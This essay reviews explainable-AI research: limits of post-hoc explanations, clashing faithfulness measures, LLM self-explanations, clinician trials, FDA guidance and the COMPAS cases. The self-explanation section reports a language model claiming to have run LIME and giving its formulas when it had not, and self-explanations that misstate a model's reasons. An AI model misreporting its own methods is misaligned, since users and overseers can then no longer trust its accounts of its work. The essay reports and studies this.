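| Anchor with exceptions | any decision tree | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (not this) | the model is any decision tree |

A counterfactual explanation gives the model's decision for only one other set of inputs. A lender might tell an applicant that $5,000 less debt would have led to approval, but some models could still refuse the same applicant with $6,000 less debt. If the lender could guarantee that the $5,000 reduction was the nearest approved case, the applicant would know that no smaller change would have been enough, but search software usually cannot guarantee this.

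The result for SHAP is less obvious, because SHAP takes account of the model's behaviour far from the case. Interventional SHAP runs the model on mixtures of the applicant's values and other people's. The result depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the features are continuous measurements, nobody else in a random sample will share one. A tree that can ask unlimited questions can put each of those other people in a tiny box of their own, give them any prediction, and leave the applicant's SHAP values unchanged. Even for models that simply add up a separate contribution from each feature, which SHAP recovers exactly, knowing what an age of 52.3 contributed reveals nothing about an age of 52.4 if the contributions can jump arbitrarily. (The proof assumes continuous data, so it does not cover models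 with only a few yes/no questions, such as the invented loan model.)

The problem with anchors is that they allow exceptions. If a rule such as "debt above $30,000" leads to refusal in 95% of cases, the other 5% could include every person in the sample to whom the rule applies. A rule without exceptions would determine the decision for all of them. However, the software estimates a rule's precision from a sample of altered cases, which cannot prove that the rule has no exceptions.

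Collecting more explanations does not help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. This is because a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy each one by changing in a tiny region. The results cast doubt on the common practice of averaging SHAP values over many cases to describe the whole model.

### Smooth functions, shallow trees and real models

The same theorems show what would make explanations informative. In the laboratory example, limiting how steep the slope can be is not enough, because the slope of $g$ is never steeper than 5 even though it swings between 5 and −5 hundreds of times. Suppose the doctor also knew that the slope cannot change by more than 2 for each unit of the reading. Then the prediction at a distance $r$ from the patient's reading can differ from the straight line by at most $r^2$ percentage points. At a reading of 5 the risk must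 be between 24% and 26%, and at 6 it must be between 26% and 34%. This limit rules out $g$ and makes the gradient useful.

For decision trees, the equivalent knowledge is a limit on depth, the number of tests the tree can apply to one case. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so it can't fit an unlimited number of cases independently. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight outputs, so an explanation can rule out a lot. A tree of depth 20 can have about a million, and the proof needs a sample at least that large before the explanation rules anything out.

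The theorem has little practical use for most lenders' models, because they are boosted ensembles that add up hundreds of trees. A single tree might need a depth of 1,200 to reproduce 400 trees of depth three. The theorem still applies, but a limit of $2^{1200}$ outputs is too high to matter.

Many neural networks are functions made of flat pieces joined at kinks. The slope jumps at each kink, so no limit on how fast it changes can hold. Günther and colleagues report similar theorems for these functions, and the usefulness of a gradient presumably depends on how large the pieces are around the case. Gradients seem unlikely to be useful for ordinary image networks, because adversarial perturbations can reverse a prediction. Günther and colleagues cite studies in which the gradients of these networks looked like noise, while those of networks trained to resist such perturbations were often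 recognisable to people. This fits the theory, but the theorems cover only tabular data.

One objection is that the proofs rely on bizarre functions that training would hardly ever produce. If nearly all the models a lender might plausibly train behave smoothly around most applicants, an explanation will usually be a good guide, even though it rules nothing out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave this probabilistic question for future work and accept that explanations can be useful hints in debugging. The theorems show that an explanation gives no grounds for conclusions about other cases without further knowledge of the model, not that most explanations mislead people. A provider could supply that knowledge by reporting, for instance, how much the gradient varies around the case, which would make the explanation informative.

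Günther and colleagues conjecture that only functions that are already simple have useful local explanations for every case. They use "simple" in a different sense from Rudin, whose conclusion sounds similar. A network with millions of parameters could be smooth enough for its gradients to be informative but still be far too complicated for anyone to follow. Post-hoc explanations could therefore be useful for black boxes that developers have deliberately made smooth, provided the people who receive the explanations know about the limit.

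### Why faithfulness has no single measure

Researchers often try to measure an explanation's faithfulness by removing features and observing how the model's score changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three well-known measures of this kind can contradict one another. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the prediction being explained, $\phi$ a list of attributions, and $R$ the set of features that the explanation ranks highest.

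Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the score. For a random change that subtracts $I$ from the input, it is the average squared error:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the top features remain, $s(x) - s(x^R)$. A small drop means these features are nearly enough to produce the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when only the top features are removed, $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$. A large drop means the prediction depended on them.

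Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four yes/no features, here called A, B, C and D, and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features present, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D. They then compare three explanations, using the two highest-ranked features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

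| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature, so their infidelity is zero. But A adds very little when C and D are both missing, since A and B alone give a score of just 1. B and C are a better answer for someone who wants to know which two features could support the prediction by themselves.

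Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the three measures assess different things and that none is faulty. A faithful explanation is an accurate one, but it is unclear what a list of numbers should be accurate about. A reader could take it as a forecast of what happens when a feature changes, as a set of features sufficient for the prediction, or as a set necessary for it. The choice should depend on the explanation's purpose, and Shanklin and colleagues work through it for the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants. This approach resolves the contradiction sensibly, but it also lets a provider pick the measure on which its own explanations score best. An auditor would want the provider to commit to a measure and justify it before seeing the results.

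The measures also disagree on real models. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model to predict which human rights the applicants in European Court of Human Rights cases said had been violated. They compared an ordinary version with one trained under an extra penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. The penalty did not make the predictions fairer or noticeably change their accuracy, but it made SHAP explanations worse on sufficiency in all five training runs. When only the top 5% of tokens (words or word fragments) remained, the predicted probability moved by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary version. Comprehensiveness hardly changed, so an auditor who used only that measure would have concluded that the two versions' explanations were equally faithful.

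Even the change in sufficiency may not reflect a change in the explanations. The software calculates sufficiency by replacing nearly the whole document with blanks, and the model never saw such documents during training. For the ordinary version, keeping 10% of the words gave almost the same result as keeping 1%. This suggests that the measure partly reflects how the model reacts to blanks, and the penalty may have changed that reaction. El Kacemi and colleagues do not settle the cause and call for measures that do not depend on masking.

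### Language models that state their own reasons

A large language model can give reasons for its own answers. These self-explanations are not strictly post-hoc explanations, because no separate procedure produces them, but it is also unclear whether they describe what the model actually does. A model that has learned from human writing can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, so the reason it gives may have nothing to do with how it reached that answer.

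*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the words in a question that influenced the model's answer with the words that influenced its explanation. If they differ, the explanation probably describes something other than the basis of the answer. Earlier work had applied such a test to only about 100 examples, but a version based on LIME needs less computation and was applied to tens of thousands. According to the study, a model can do well on other tests of consistency even when the two sets of words do not match. However, because the test relies on LIME's attributions, it shares LIME's weaknesses.

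In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared self-explanations with post-hoc methods. The task was to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera in two shops' catalogues. Three language models (ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B) had to score the importance of each part of the records and propose a change that would reverse their answer. The researchers then removed the parts with the highest scores and measured how quickly performance fell. Post-hoc methods scored below 0.1 on this measure and self-explanations between 0.13 and 0.32 (lower is better). Proposed changes that replaced whole fields, such as a title or a price, reversed the answer 63–81% of the time for self-explanations and 82–100% for post-hoc methods.

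The comparison favours the post-hoc methods, because they work by altering the input and running the model again, which is also how the study scores them. One of them keeps altering a record until the answer changes, which is why its changes always worked. Still, 19–37% of the whole-field changes proposed in the self-explanations did not reverse the answer, and in each of those cases the explanation was clearly wrong about the model's own behaviour. The self-explanations also depended on how the researchers phrased the request. For Claude and Llama, different prompts often produced feature rankings that were only weakly correlated.

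Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated the importance scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, although it had not run LIME, and a few of its replies admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run the full LIME procedure. Llama's account changed from one record to the next. A detailed description of a method is therefore not evidence that the model used it. Claude's explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, with two of the three types of prompt. The post-hoc methods did not show this difference.

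*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) shares the doubts about self-explanations but objects to testing them by removing words. Language models are sensitive to wording, and even asking for an explanation or adding "Please answer this question" can make their answers worse. If removing a word changes an answer, the cause may be the odd wording that results rather than the word's importance.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids the problem by testing whether a model's self-explanations help to predict what it will do. Other language models predicted the first model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best models. Larger models gave more helpful explanations within one family of open models, but there was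 no clear trend among proprietary ones. This test is close to an experimental version of Günther and colleagues' question, except that it measures how much an explanation helps on average instead of what it rules out with certainty.

These results are compatible with those of Teofili and colleagues, because a self-explanation can contain real information about a model's general tendencies and still give the wrong reason for a particular answer. Someone deciding whether to use a model could benefit from that information, but a patient or borrower who wants to know the reason for one decision would need further evidence. Teofili and colleagues suggest treating the stated reasons as guesses about which features to test, then running a post-hoc method on those features alone. In their experiments, this was nearly as faithful as the full post-hoc search and used between a tenth and a hundredth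 of the computation.

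## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

Doctors might decide better with an unfaithful explanation, or no better with a faithful one, so only studies with clinicians can show whether an explanation improves decisions. Besides trust and reliance, these studies measure how sure clinicians are of their own answers (confidence) and how often those answers are right (accuracy). An explanation can change one of these four without changing the others.

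In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants gave an AI system's wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than its correct ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones. A researcher who had measured only trust, and not reliance, might have concluded that they would reject bad advice.

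### A randomised trial with a biased model

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in December 2023. In the trial, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

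Participants first assessed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then assessed six patients with an AI model's rating of each diagnosis. For three of the six, the ratings came from a standard model. For the other three, they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen 226 participants also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that had most influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only the ratings. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

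| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have helped, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no model.

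*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' own university, the University of Michigan, includes an X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The biased model had learned to estimate age, and its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, even though the heatmap showed the fault. Zech's heatmaps gave the same kind of warning about the word PORTABLE, but Zech was looking for faults in a network, while these clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

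Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. For example, a heatmap over the collarbones shows which area the model used, but not that the model was using it to estimate the patient's age. A clinician could easily assume the model had detected a subtle sign there, or ignore the heatmap because pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis in an 85-year-old.

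Whether a hospital would benefit from such a model depends on how often it goes wrong. Suppose it behaves like the standard model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. On the trial's estimates, ratings alone would raise average accuracy if the biased behaviour affected fewer than about 20% of patients. Adding heatmaps would raise that limit to about 33%, but the difference is very uncertain because it depends on two small effects of the heatmaps. The harm from bias is much clearer, so finding the bias before release would do more good than adding heatmaps.

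The trial tested only heatmaps and used written cases instead of real patients. Each participant saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice the bias.

### Estimating the age of an unborn baby

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured trust, confidence, reliance and accuracy in the same group of people. Nine sonographers (specialists in ultrasound scanning) and one trainee obstetrician estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this first alone, then with the model's predictions, and then with both predictions and explanations, with at least a day between rounds.

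The explanations were part of the model rather than post-hoc. The model compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images and bases its estimate on the similarities. The clinicians saw the four most important comparisons, which accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
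| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The predictions clearly improved accuracy. Adding explanations slightly increased confidence but had no significant effect on anything else in the table. The researchers tested the change in error as if different people had taken part in the two stages ($p = 0.6$). A paired test, which compares each clinician with themselves, is usually more sensitive, but on the ten individual results it also shows no clear effect ($p \approx 0.35$).

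Weight of advice is a measure of reliance. If $\hat{y}_1$ is a clinician's unaided estimate, $\hat{y}_2$ the later estimate and $\hat{y}_m$ the model's, then

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2}{\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_m}$$

If a clinician first estimates 150 days, sees the model's estimate of 170 and then changes their own to 163, they have moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model, a weight of 0.65. The weight doesn't show whether moving was wise. Nicolson and colleagues therefore count reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than their first one, or did not move towards it when its estimate was no closer.

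The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians would have done better by always copying it. When they had explanations, they ignored better advice roughly twice as often as they followed worse advice. In Jabbour's trial, by contrast, clinicians did worse because they followed the biased model too readily. A good explanation would have to increase reliance on the model in the first study and reduce it in Jabbour's.

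The effect of explanations also varied widely among the ten clinicians. Six reduced their error, by up to 7.1 days, and four increased it, by up to 4.6 days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including years of experience, predicted who would. After seeing the explanations, one clinician lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped looking at them. Another, who found it interesting to see how the model reached its estimates, had the largest increase in error. A third thought that proof of the model's accuracy would be enough of an explanation.

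The study was small, and the task was artificial, since sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the small rise in confidence may reflect practice, as Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge. Practice could also explain some of the fall in error.

### What reviews of the evidence found

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models. The table counts the studies that measured each outcome directly:

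| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the 23 studies that found better decisions compared an explained model with no model at all. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The review counts this as an improvement, although the predictions accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained and the other 0.8 points were not significant. When the explanations led the surgeons to change their answers, 31% of the changes were wrong.

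Small samples are another weakness. The median study had ten clinicians, and at least one had a single clinician. One or two unusual people in so small a group can create an apparent benefit or hide a real one. Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, a rating they gave automatically to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. They rated only eight as low risk. The largest study had 118 participants, who were not experts, so the review does not include Jabbour's trial.

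Three of the eight low-risk studies found that heatmaps or similar displays did not improve diagnosis. One was the study of neurosurgeons. In another, 28 clinicians made less accurate breast cancer diagnoses when they saw more detailed explanations, and their trust did not change. In the third, 45 doctors in a working emergency department received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of possible COVID-19 cases. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. Another study of clinical use, at three centres, did report significantly better diagnoses, though.

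Clinicians may not notice when an explanation fails to help them. Another low-risk study tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of explanation, and they often overestimated how well they understood them. High ratings for understanding or usefulness are therefore weak evidence that clinicians can use an explanation correctly.

Reviews that go beyond imaging are also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covered 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of showing the model's uncertainty. In 38 of these, such features made the model easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, some types of explanation increased mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the model too much. Given these counts, at least seven studies must have found both benefit and harm.

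*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compared explainability with other influences on clinicians. The most consistent influences were whether the model's advice was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI. Only five of the reviewed studies measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. Without all three, it is hard to know whether an explanation failed because clinicians distrusted the model, ignored it, or followed it when it was wrong.

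### Heatmaps, examples and concepts

The type of explanation seems to matter. Ud Din and colleagues found that heatmaps and other attributions, used in 37 of the 51 studies, often made clinicians think better of a model but seldom improved their diagnoses in the more careful studies. In one study of ten clinicians, agreement with the model was 86% even on cases that the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they left out of their main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. Heatmaps, alone or with numerical scores, did not make those radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

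Eleven studies used examples, such as similar past cases or counterfactual images. Only two studies in the review found that explanations made clinicians better at resisting wrong predictions, and both were in this group. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs gave clinicians something to compare with their own view, while a heatmap shows only support for the model's answer. This plausibly made them think harder, but the studies were too small to establish it. In the study with 118 participants, people trusted counterfactual images more than LIME heatmaps and were more satisfied with them, though greater trust is not necessarily an advantage if the model is sometimes wrong.

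Six studies used concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals reviewed explanations of pregnancy scans based on anatomical landmarks and image quality, and judged them useful in about three-quarters of cases. These ratings don't show whether the explanations improved decisions. Studies of prostate MRI provide a closer comparison. Ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, largely because the maps highlighted the wrong places, and a companion study found that such maps did not improve lesion detection. Seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based explanations reported better understanding and trust, and scored lesions more accurately.

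The evidence is thin for Ud Din and colleagues' conclusion that explanations based on examples and concepts can help clinicians without making them complacent. In one of the studies they reviewed, scores for concepts and comparisons with typical examples made six clinicians more confident in the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. The comparisons in Nicolson and colleagues' study, also a kind of example, had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy.

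The timing of an explanation may matter too. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief disturbances in overnight sleep recordings, using a model either from the start or to check their work afterwards. One version gave only the model's answers. The other also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and post-hoc attributions for each disturbance. When participants used the model as a later check, their median performance at finding individual disturbances was about 30% better with the second version than with the first. However, checking took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start.

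This is one of the more favourable results for explanations, but the attributions may not have caused it. A confidence score alone could have shown participants which answers to examine. Participants' answers were also judged by the same standard used to train the model, so agreeing with the model would tend to raise their scores.

### Conflicting explanations, junior staff and conversational AI

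In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians react when post-hoc methods disagree. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The researchers showed the clinicians the three main factors behind an alert according to each of two methods. In one case, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's ordinary alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. In the other case, both methods listed the sign but ranked it differently.

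The clinicians were not very concerned about the disagreement as long as the alert was accurate. This is reasonable if an alert only prompts someone to examine the patient. But every alert in the exercise was correct, and clinicians on a ward don't know in advance whether an alert is correct. A clinician who uses the listed factors to decide whether to believe an alert, or what to treat first, could make a different decision depending on which method the software used. Rahman and colleagues collected opinions in interviews and did not test whether this happens.

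They also report that clinicians valued explanations most for complex or unfamiliar problems, and less as they became familiar with a tool. Two of the 14 said that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. Kraft and colleagues cite experimental work by Gaube and colleagues that gives this view some support. In that work, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, and experts did not benefit significantly. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes another study in which explanations supported less experienced staff but could also encourage over-reliance and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that fits what one already believes.

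Experience alone does not determine who benefits from explanations. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, showing clinicians similar cases improved accuracy and was particularly helpful to specialists. Someone still learning to read X-rays may gain the most from a heatmap that shows where to look, but may also be the least able to tell when it highlights the wrong place. A hospital that gives explanations mainly to junior staff should therefore check how those staff perform when the model is wrong.

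*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for a chatbot to explain its diagnosis: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease using the chatbot. The researchers also varied how often the chatbot was wrong.

Doctors trusted the highlighted text most, found the decision tree least demanding and took longest with the flowchart. The explanation's format had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy depended on the chatbot's reliability, at 97.5% with the more reliable version and 95.5% with the less reliable one. With scores this high, a better format could have improved accuracy only slightly. No group used the chatbot without explanations, so the study didn't test whether explanations helped.

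### What medical regulators ask

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that legally counts as a medical device. A law passed in 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding. Exempt software:

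1. does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as heart tracings
2. works with medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and clinical guidelines
3. supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing it
4. enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

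The fourth criterion is the closest the FDA comes to requiring an explanation, but software has to meet it only to avoid regulation as a device. Software that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is regulated as a device however well its output is explained. The fourth criterion therefore matters mainly for software that works with patients' records.

It also does not specifically require a post-hoc explanation. The FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for and which inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should include the results of clinical studies and enough about the data for clinicians to judge whether their own patients are similar. For each patient, the software should point out relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected values. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better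 if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. A feature attribution might help with this last point, but much of what the FDA recommends concerns the evidence behind the model.

The FDA's concern is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, explain that this bias grows when a decision is urgent, because clinicians have no time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions, such as an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), therefore fails the fourth criterion. The intensive-care doctors whom Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed in Toronto wanted explanations for a similar alarm, one for cardiac arrest, but the FDA assumes that doctors in that position would not have time to review the basis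 of the warning properly.

The evidence supports the worry about automation bias, since the biased model in Jabbour's trial lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. It gives much less support to the idea that clinicians will catch errors if they can see the basis of a recommendation. The heatmaps in that trial showed that the model was using the wrong part of the image, yet most of the loss in accuracy remained. The trial did not directly test the FDA's criterion, because it used images and did not give clinicians the information about data, validation and missing values that the FDA recommends. The doctors in Toronto asked for some of that information, but none of the studies described here tested whether it helps clinicians reject bad advice.

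The criterion also depends on what the developer intends the software to enable. The guidance says only that developers may need to test usability in some cases. A stricter rule could require developers to include wrong recommendations in these tests and report how often clinicians followed them.

The FDA has separate transparency principles for machine-learning devices, including those that read images. According to Strong and colleagues, one of these principles focuses on how well the clinician and the model perform together. This focus fits the evidence better than a demand for explanations, because it directs attention to the resulting decisions. The World Health Organization's guidance on large models that handle several kinds of data also emphasises transparency and the involvement of qualified professionals.

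The European Union's AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems can interpret the output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". Nicolson and colleagues object that this assumes explanations improve oversight, when four of the ten clinicians in their study did worse with them. Their results vary too much to show that the explanations caused those four to do worse, but they show that a regulator can't assume explanations will help. Ud Din and colleagues similarly conclude that the evidence does not support treating just any explanation as a safety measure.

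The FDA is still deciding how to assess medical devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them after release, and it asked for comments on both in August 2026. It plans to draft guidance on generative AI and complete its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). If developers submit trust ratings as evidence that a chatbot's explanations work, Chu and colleagues' results are a reason to ask for data on doctors' diagnostic accuracy too, because the format that doctors trusted most did not make them significantly more accurate.

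## What does secrecy cost a defendant, and would an explanation help?

A defendant who doubts a risk score often can't find out how the software calculated it, and can't overrule it the way a doctor can overrule a model's advice after examining the patient. The best-known example of such software is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which estimates how likely someone is to break the law again.

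According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the software uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It separately identifies needs, such as housing or help with drug use. The scores compare a person with a group and do not measure that person's own risk. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even without any violent offence.

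Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. Judges later began to consult it at sentencing, and New York's parole board has used it when deciding whom to release. The company treats the formula as a trade secret. If Rudin is right that people could understand the formula once they saw it, publishing it would make a post-hoc explanation unnecessary.

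### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

The defence lawyer Rebecca Wexler described one prisoner's struggle with a COMPAS score in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. About 26 years later, he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had gone a decade without breaking a prison rule. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct as a significant concern.

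The staff member who completed Rodríguez's form had ticked "yes" for question 19: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez could see that the answer was wrong but not whether it mattered, so he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers were the same as his except for question 19. For another man, staff changed only that answer, from "yes" to "no", and the man's score fell from 8 to 1. Rodríguez had in effect built a counterfactual explanation by hand. It was strong evidence but not proof, since the same change could have had a smaller effect on someone whose other answers were different.

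In September 2016 the staff member agreed in writing that the answer should be changed, but nobody had corrected the score when Rodríguez went before the board again in January 2017. This time the board granted parole, and he left prison in mid-May, as Wexler reported in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

The error may therefore have added about ten months to his time in prison, but a correct score might not have freed him any sooner. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that New York's board sometimes refused parole to people with low COMPAS scores. In 90% of the sampled interviews, the original crime was at least part of the reason for refusal.

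### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy itself. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the score as one of several reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

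Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his rights to be sentenced on accurate information, as an individual and without regard to his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. The court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 answers listed there, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

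The court did restrict how judges use the scores. Judges may use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor on supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who decides that someone is too dangerous to supervise in the community has more or less decided on prison.

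Reports that contain a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

- the company has refused to reveal how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that the scores may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

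These warnings are sensible, but a judge cannot tell from them how far to discount a score of 8, or whether a particular defendant's score is more likely to be too high or too low.

The court allowed COMPAS to use sex, on the ground that it made the predictions more accurate, without knowing how the software used it. Loomis said that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that men and women got the same assessment, and that the software then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account. Changing "male" to "female" on Loomis's form and running the software again might have largely settled the question. The score should fall if Loomis was right. It should probably rise if the state was right, because men reoffend more on average, so the same raw result would rank higher among women.

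### Which disclosure would reveal a wrong answer?

Rudin notes that COMPAS requires more than 130 answers and that data-entry errors seem to be common. Suppose that staff get each of 130 answers wrong 1% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a form contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

The 1% error rate is an assumption, and many of the errors might not matter. Northpointe's guide says that the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, so a wrong answer about housing may not affect them at all. But outsiders can't tell which errors matter without the formula. Checking the 21 answers in Loomis's report would not have been enough. If they are among the 130, correcting all of them would still leave a 67% chance of at least one error in the other 109.

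For Rodríguez, different disclosures would have answered different questions:

| Disclosure | What he could have learned from it |
|---|---|
| The completed form | That the answer to question 19 was wrong |
| A new score with that answer corrected | How much the error had raised his score |
| The formula | The effect of every answer, and how COMPAS combines question 19 with the official disciplinary record |
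| Results of validation studies | How often the scores are wrong for prisoners like him |

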